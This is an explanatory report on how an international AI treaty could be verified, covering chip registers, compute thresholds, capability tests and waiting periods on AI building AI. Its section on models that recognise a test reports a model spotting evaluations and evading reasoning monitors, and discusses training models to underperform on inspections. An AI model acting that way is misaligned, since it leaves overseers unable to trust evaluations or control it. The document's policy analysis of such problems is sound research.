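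Military data centres are likely to be the hardest sites to inspect. Barnett doubts that states would open them to foreign inspectors. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier to accept but gives governments a reason to call a site sensitive. In Antarctica, refusing access is plainly a breach, but if access depended on a site's sensitivity, inspectors would first have to argue about its classification.

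Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak, and companies and investors would lose money. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers over hardware and researchers, but they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. The register would also give each government a list of its rival's most important computing sites. The draft treats this as an advantage, because states could more easily disable chips that someone was misusing, but a defence ministry might see the register as a list of targets.

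The place-based treaties of the Cold War lasted where governments had another way to meet their military needs, such as testing nuclear weapons underground. A government that gave up control of its large data centres would have no obvious substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten find it technically feasible to monitor chips whose location is known. They do not examine legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and these problems account for most of what stopped earlier agreements.

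### Checking where a chip is

Verifying chips' locations remotely would make the register easier to trust. The idea has developed furthest in American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies using a secret key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways.

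The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. But owners can distort the timing, and an adversary who takes over a server can falsify the result. The method also cannot track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. Missing replies would be useful evidence under a treaty only if the parties already knew how many chips should reply.

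Inspectors who visit a site can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China when inspectors arrived, and the conspirators had put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment actually runs. They also suggest asking owners, at random, to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard if the chip were in another country.

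Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and negotiators may include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

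The committee's version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the government choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, and chips are much easier to move than an Antarctic runway. The bill also covers only chips that are exported or already abroad. That suits an export control, but under a treaty China would want the same assurance about chips in Texas.

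### Training across many sites

Some developers have a commercial reason to divide training between sites, because a local power grid may not be able to supply one enormous data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Satellites could still see all 23 sites.

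Small sites are a greater concern for a treaty. The largest published training run using the leading method for slow connections produced a model with about 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), well short of the frontier. Google and others are still improving the methods. Rahman calculates that a determined developer could, at extra cost, exceed every existing or proposed limit on training by using sites too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule. The details are uncertain because the calculation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, but research is clearly moving toward training of this kind.

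Linking sites in this way is illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which counts chips that work together as one cluster. Detecting the breach is much harder than banning it, because each site looks lawful and only the connection between them breaks the rules. Rahman considers internet monitoring a weak remedy and has more confidence in registers of chips, limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, whistleblowers and traditional intelligence. These measures all track equipment or people, so a boundary drawn around buildings would depend on controls that have little to do with place.

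### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where solar panels can receive almost continuous sunlight. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch a million computing satellites, and Blue Origin has asked to launch 51,600. Google has proposed launches from as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace has similar plans. The references in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) show that regulators have accepted SpaceX's application for filing, a step that comes before any decision on approval. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who has an obvious interest in the forecast, as estimating in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

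The same source gives Musk's design figure of 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton of satellite. At roughly a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a one-ton satellite would carry about 100 H100-equivalents, six times the limit in the draft treaty. Radar could track such a satellite as easily as any other, so nobody could hide it as an owner might hide a container of chips. But the Outer Space Treaty does not restrict computing in orbit and gives no one the right to inspect a satellite. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Parties to such an agreement would have to keep large clusters out of orbit, or inspect the chips before launch and rely on remote checks afterwards.

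## Can a limit on training compute mark a clear line?

Even with a complete register of AI chips, a treaty would still need rules on what their owners may do with them. Most proposals for an AI treaty set a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, so a one followed by 24 zeros is written as 10^24.

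### How to count a training run

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, so they need to know how to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. The training run in one of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved half of that, the total was about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

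The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a run will cross a limit.

This is a large part of why people favour limiting compute. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add that compute is objective, that others can verify it afterwards, and that leading models need so much of it that a limit can avoid affecting universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

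Counting training compute still requires some decisions. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. Under the Commission's guidelines, if they generate 100 private examples and keep the best ten, they must count the computation for all 100. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25.

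### A ban at 10^24

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, sets three limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must report each run beforehand and let the treaty's technical body review all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
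- For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. That assumes the chips run at their full rated speed, and two or three weeks is more realistic.

The ban would start at a size that some existing models have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better methods, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. They cite the 1922 naval treaty, under which governments scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below current levels.

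The draft also treats any unauthorised run that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's motive. But purpose still matters for exceptions, because the technical body could allow larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. It would then have to judge, for example, whether a model proposed for medicine had only medical uses.

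### Numbers a thousand times apart

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that four set a compute limit. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 as an initial ceiling. Two other plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set the ban at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25.

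No law yet bans training above a set amount of compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, California then adopted the same threshold, combined with a test of the company's revenue. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators dropped a test based on the cost of training, and the law now covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for the largest models kept their original timetable.

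| Proposal or law | Line in FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban, with monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten classify it |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban, with licences from 10^25 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessments, incident reports and security duties |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports, for large companies |

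The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, but this does not show that no number stands out, because the writers were not trying to match each other as Schelling's players were. They also want different things from a ban. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, relies on licences for a wide range of models below the ban, while Scher and colleagues want to stop progress near its present level.

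All of these thresholds are whole powers of ten, which leaves only four candidates between 10^24 and 10^27. Like the roads on Schelling's map, each is easy to name but none is unique. Two governments that picked neighbouring powers would differ by a factor of ten. The best candidate may be 10^25, which appears in European law and in three of the four proposals. However, it triggers a ban in one proposal, a licence requirement in two and a set of duties in the European law. American law uses 10^26. A 2024 draft AI law by Chinese scholars, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, refers to models that reach "a certain level" of compute but gives no figure. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to an agreement, therefore have no number in common.

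Zero was an obvious limit for poison gas and nuclear tests, but a ban on all training would include the models students train for homework. A freeze at the size of the largest existing training run would be easier to justify than any power of ten. But outsiders often don't know how large that run was, because developers have published so little that Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate the training compute of only some models.

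Negotiators could still agree on a figure without a focal point, as the American and Soviet leaders did on 150 kilotons in 1974. A focal point would matter more if the parties had to keep changing the figure, because each change would reopen the question of where to stop.

### A thousand chips for a month

Chips seldom reach their peak speed in training. Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. A thousand of them do 4 × 10^17 a second, so the time they need to reach 10^24 is:

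10^24 / (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site with 1,000 H100s draws about a megawatt, which is too little for satellites to find it reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that put the number of known data centres of at least that size somewhere between about 1,300 and 30,000 worldwide. The limits in the other proposals would require much larger sites:

| Limit in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days | Approximate power | Can satellites find the site? |
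|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Not reliably |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |
| 10^27 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Yes, and it is very difficult to hide |

A patient cheat needs fewer chips. The same thousand H100s would reach 10^25 in about 290 days, though 10^27 would take them 79 years.

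A lower limit also requires inspectors to watch sites more closely. The Scher draft's limit of 10^24, which its supporters consider the safest, is therefore the hardest to verify. A site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 on its own. Under a limit of 10^27, inspectors who knew only how many chips the site had could check it for new equipment and connections to other sites, and largely ignore what it was computing. The same site would pass 10^24 in less than three days, so under the Scher draft they would need to know what its chips were doing almost continuously.

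### Better methods

A limit of 10^24 training operations would stay fixed, but better algorithms and data would let developers achieve more within it each year. Researchers disagree widely about how much more.

The Scher draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Gundlach and colleagues reach about the same rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025), after separating out the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares this with two other estimates, which are equivalent to the compute needed falling by factors of roughly 2.8 and 4 a year.

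Other measurements fall well outside that range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a rate of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI puts the rate at several times a year and possibly ten or more, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and combines the results for those levels using subjective weights.

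If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of ten is log 10 / log r. For a ban at 10^24, the estimates give:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP does what takes 10^25 today | Time until it does what takes 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
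| Epoch AI, fast case | 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months | 20 months |

Depending on the estimate, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest bans equals anywhere from 20 months to 15 years of progress. These rates are averages, and a single invention can make the change come sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at their assumed rate.

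A ban with a low compute threshold may lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research which found that most of the efficiency gain in early training came from a few methods that help more as runs get larger. Such a method might double efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiply it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers confined to small runs would gain less from it and find it harder to discover. But a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is close to the upper end of that range, so this effect would give the ban only limited protection.

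Growth at the frontier causes the opposite problem for existing laws. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models to identify the leading ones while also being too lax to cap ability.

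### Ways around the count

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to the total that a treaty limits.

Daley notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can gain new abilities from more computation after training, without another training run. The Scher draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so letting a finished model think for longer does not count. The draft acknowledges that a breakthrough in using models this way would endanger the agreement, possibly with little warning.

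Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the stronger model. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models, but Cooley reports that legislators later removed that provision. One practical reason to leave out the stronger model's compute is that a developer using another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. But a distilled model can then gain some of the benefit of a 10^26 run while its own total stays at 10^24. The Scher draft would ban training new models of the larger size, but many of the 50 to 100 existing models above its limit are openly available.

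Developers could also split a training run between several companies, with each continuing where the last stopped and reporting only its own share. Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. On that rule alone, three companies could each add 30 per cent and nearly double the total without any of them becoming a provider. A treaty could require inspectors to add up all the compute ever used to train a model, but they would need to trace its history through several companies and perhaps several countries.

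Runs split between companies are therefore mainly an accounting problem, which better rules could reduce. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because a developer can benefit from them while staying within the limit. The Scher draft restricts research to address this problem, but doing so extends the agreement beyond compute, which inspectors can count, to what scientists may study.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

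Daley considers a milder agreement than a ban. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and allow it only under monitoring. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each government would get warning of what the other was building without having to stop its own work.

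Both governments might want this if they expect development to continue and don't think a short lead would bring lasting dominance. If a small lead could be decisive, the leading government would be worse off if it gave warning. Daley assumes that the two governments share enough interest in an agreement and asks what would happen when they tried to verify it.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here too, but Daley argues that AI makes it self-reinforcing. Suppose China releases only regular totals of chip use. Good analysis of those totals, together with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers, might still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly China could mobilise its chips in a crisis. China would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from the same stored data. So China releases less, the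 United States becomes less certain that China is complying, and American officials ask for more. Opponents in Washington can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which would require still more access. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

Daley supports the argument with history and reasoning, not measurements, and the history is mixed. Better satellites seem to have helped the superpowers limit their missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union could not stop a satellite from photographing its silos, whereas the owner of a data centre can refuse to release its records. Daley's feedback should therefore be strongest where a limit depends on such records. That again favours a high limit over a low one, since inspectors can check a high limit largely by counting chips.

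Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can see exactly what information leaves the site, and to test the methods jointly before governments commit to positions. Researchers have reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that they could do so across a whole agreement against a hostile intelligence service. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. If progress continued for that long at the middle estimates above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than a billion.

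### Changing the number

Defenders of compute limits reply that the parties can revise them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should meet regularly and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. They don't want to replace the compute limit with ability tests, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, but they think a broad set of tests could show how outdated the limit has become. The panel would still have to agree on which tests to use.

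Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so the limit would keep up with the technology only while both governments kept agreeing to tighten it.

The EU has had an easier version of this problem. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission can revise the 10^25 line by a delegated act, without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the number, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so. If one institution hesitates over a change that would probably spare companies paperwork, two rivals could find it much harder to keep tightening their own limits.

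Some people would raise the limit instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how states might do this in steps as safety research advances. Finke would fix a period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke also points out that AI would keep advancing under a compute limit, because data and algorithms would go on improving. An unchanged limit would therefore become looser in practice, and negotiators would have to lower it to maintain the restraint they had agreed on.

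Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but defend it as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The European rules work roughly this way. The Commission can place the stricter duties on a model below 10^25, and the developer of a model above that line can argue that those duties should not apply. The guidelines also use a lower line, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training used ten times that much compute.

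Mistakes matter less in a filter than in a ban. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, officials can still add it later. Compute looks well suited for this, provided that somebody keeps the threshold up to date. But a filter does not limit anything by itself, so two governments that used one would still need to agree on what to do when a closer review of a model found something alarming.

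### Kilotons and FLOP

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for their limit on training compute. Both limits are numbers on a continuous scale, and neither marks a point where danger suddenly begins. The 1974 treaty, however, limited explosive yield directly. Governments cared about yield partly because it affected which warheads they could develop, but 150 kilotons was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. Training compute is a proxy for a model's ability, and 10^24 FLOP will probably produce a more capable model in 2028 than it did in 2025.

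Training compute is in one respect easier to measure than the yields of nuclear tests, which seismologists argued over for a decade. A developer can estimate it to within 30 per cent by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, and inspectors with reliable logs could do the same. Disputes over a compute limit would probably be more about which operations to count and whether the logs were complete than about the arithmetic.

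An underground bomb also shook the ground in other countries whether or not the tester cooperated, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Inspectors who suspect a run have to find the building or obtain its records, and Daley stresses that they need to do so before the run ends. A government that finishes a forbidden run already has the model and can copy it, whereas one that secretly tested a 300-kiloton device still had to build and deploy the warhead.

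## Can an agreement be drawn around what an AI system is able to do?

Governments fear what AI systems could do, such as guide a terrorist through making a pathogen or do the work of a whole research laboratory. Training compute is only a proxy for such abilities. A capability line, a limit defined by what an AI system can do, covers the dangerous abilities directly. A ban on systems that can help an amateur make a pathogen would mean much the same in 2030 as in 2026, even if developers had learned to train such a system with a hundredth of the compute.

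Governments have limited weapons by capability before. The 1987 missile treaty banned missiles by their range, a single number with an agreed definition. An AI system has many abilities, and negotiators would first have to choose which ones to forbid.

### The lines people have proposed

Four abilities come up most often:

- Help with mass-casualty weapons: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, set a "High" level in April 2025 for models that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a new one.
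- Self-replication: more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Their examples include a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.
- Automated AI research: under the same OpenAI framework, one sign of a Critical model is that it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep this up for several months.
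- Superintelligence: Scher and colleagues define this as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the project.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest models, shows that the company still tests for High and Critical abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

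These lines have short names, but many cases don't fall clearly on either side. Any program with permission to copy files can copy itself, so "no self-replication" is a less absolute rule than "no gas". The call's signatories presumably meant a system that finds its own computers and keeps running when its owners try to stop it, but a system could do each of those things partly or with help.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He says people often treat it as all or nothing when it is a broad spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor "without any human intervention and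 understanding". A ban at that far end would come closest to a limit of zero, but if it were carelessly worded, a developer could get round it by having one employee approve each step.

OpenAI's test of speed avoids that problem, but only OpenAI knows how long its progress took in 2024. OpenAI might also progress faster simply because it had bought more chips.

### What a test can show

Suppose an agreement forbade models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they would choose safer tasks that require similar knowledge. They would give the model tools and good instructions, remove whatever made it refuse, and compare its results with those of experts or of novices working without it. Somebody would have to judge from the results whether the model had the forbidden ability. The tasks are also a proxy for that ability, though a much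 closer one than compute.

Developers already pay for or permit some testing of this kind. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of a model that OpenAI released on 17 November. The testers got access on 26 October and delivered their first findings four days later. They tried several versions, including one with no biological safeguards, and found mixed changes in biological ability but no clear jump. When OpenAI switched off one layer of safeguards, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests.

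A treaty would have to limit the version of a model without safeguards, because a government that controls the model can remove them. OpenAI let SecureBio test such a version, but a defence ministry would be far less willing to give one to foreign inspectors.

If a model completes a hard task that it has not memorised, it has the ability being tested. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Ability tests would therefore seldom lead to a false accusation against a state, but they could easily miss a violation. The American analysts who monitored the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests erred in the opposite direction, towards false alarms.

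The testers also have no instrument that would settle a dispute. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such checks rest on physical measurements, which experts on either side can validate independently. They find no equivalent that can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Some researchers study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

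More training can also bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of their training. After the later stages, they scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A government could therefore show inspectors a model at the earlier stage, pass the test and carry on training. Russia's 9M729 missile raised a similar difficulty, because Russia chose how far to fly it in tests.

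### Models that recognise a test

Testing is even less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than earlier models. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects awareness of evaluation and training to increase.

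The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests comes mostly from tests of its behaviour rather than its abilities, and it doesn't show that the model deliberately failed a test to hide a dangerous ability. But a treaty also has to deal with owners who want their models to score low on capability tests. Volkswagen built software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test, and regulators took years to discover it. A state could similarly train a model to do badly on anything that resembled an inspection, and this becomes easier as models get better at recognising tests.

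### Finding out too late

Inspectors can add up compute during a training run, but they cannot detect a forbidden ability until a model has it. By then the model already exists, and inspectors would find it very hard to confirm that every copy had been deleted.

An agreement could avoid this if developers could predict abilities from the early stages of a project. They can predict some overall measures quite well, but not which abilities will come with them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a post in which Pachocki expects the next models to bring further transformative abilities. Pachocki adds, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be", and says developers may not yet be testing for them. A treaty that listed forbidden abilities would miss any that nobody had thought of.

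The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly AI systems can pass a limit set on their capabilities. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, less time than the nearly two years governments took to negotiate the seabed treaty.

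Freelance work is not a dangerous ability in itself, and some dangerous abilities may grow more slowly. For a treaty, the size of the latest increase matters more than the total rise. Anthropic also reports about 21 per cent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If an agreement had set a limit at 30 per cent, inspectors would have seen those two models below it and then one well above it, with no earlier result close to the limit as a warning.

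### A limit measured in time

One answer is to set the limit well short of the danger and measure the gap by the time a violator would need to cross it. The 2015 nuclear deal, for example, let Iran go on enriching uranium but restricted its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, so that producing enough material for one bomb would take about a year instead of two or three months. Other governments would have that year to notice a breach and respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

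In an AI agreement of this type, the parties would set limits on model capability and the number of chips together. With fewer chips, a party that cheated would advance more slowly, so the agreement could allow a somewhat more capable model. The parties would also lower the capability limit whenever someone discovered a more efficient way to train models.

The time this allows is harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. Half a bomb's worth of uranium does not help anyone enrich the other half, whereas a better model can help its developers build the next one. Take an invented scale on which the permitted model is 20 points short of a dangerous one and developers gain 10 points a year. At a steady pace a cheat needs two years. If the pace doubles every year, the points gained after t years are:

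10 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 20 when t is about 1.25, so a cheat would need fifteen months instead of two years. If the pace doubled every six months, a cheat would need less than a year.

Supporters of the idea therefore suggest aiming for two or three years, in the hope that the true figure would be at least one. If fully automated AI research is only a year or two away, some existing models already exceed the permitted level, and developers would have to delete models they now sell. Even then, the starting point could not go below the best openly released models, because people all over the world have copies.

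A time limit addresses what matters to a government, which is whether it could react before a rival finished. In Iran, inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and anyone could use those figures to work out the time within fairly narrow limits. But for AI, the two governments would have to agree on a forecast of research that nobody has done yet. The warning time also starts only when somebody notices the breach.

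### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a different use of time. One of its five principles for American legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

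Companies could still build stronger models under this rule, which fits Amodei's view that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The wait would give people time to study each model before it began to shape its successor. Compliance would also depend on a date rather than on a vague judgment of how much of the research AI is doing, though training has several stages and the law would need to define when the waiting period starts.

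Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models during "the first 14 days after training", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security researchers may use the model at once. That exception is sensible, but it makes the limit depend on purpose again, which is a problem because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful for research.

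Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much delay these waits would buy:

| Wait for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The delays are short because researchers keep working during a wait, using the previous model, which is only a little out of date.

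Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, gets a larger figure by assuming no progress happens during the waits. Six generations of models at 14 days each would then add 84 days, which Häggström still regards as hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more favourable and values the shorter wait partly as practice, but thinks safety will need many years of slower development, which will probably require an agreement with China.

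Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If that view and Lifland's estimates are both roughly right, the United States could impose the 60-to-90-day wait alone and keep most of its lead. A wait long enough to satisfy Lifland would last several times as long as the lead, so the United States would want China to accept it too.

### Who decides that a model is much stronger?

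The rule depends on the words "significantly greater". A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If each new model were 5 per cent better than the last on some agreed scale, none might seem significantly stronger, yet the fifteenth would be about twice as good as the original. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait, but it would still need a scale to measure the difference.

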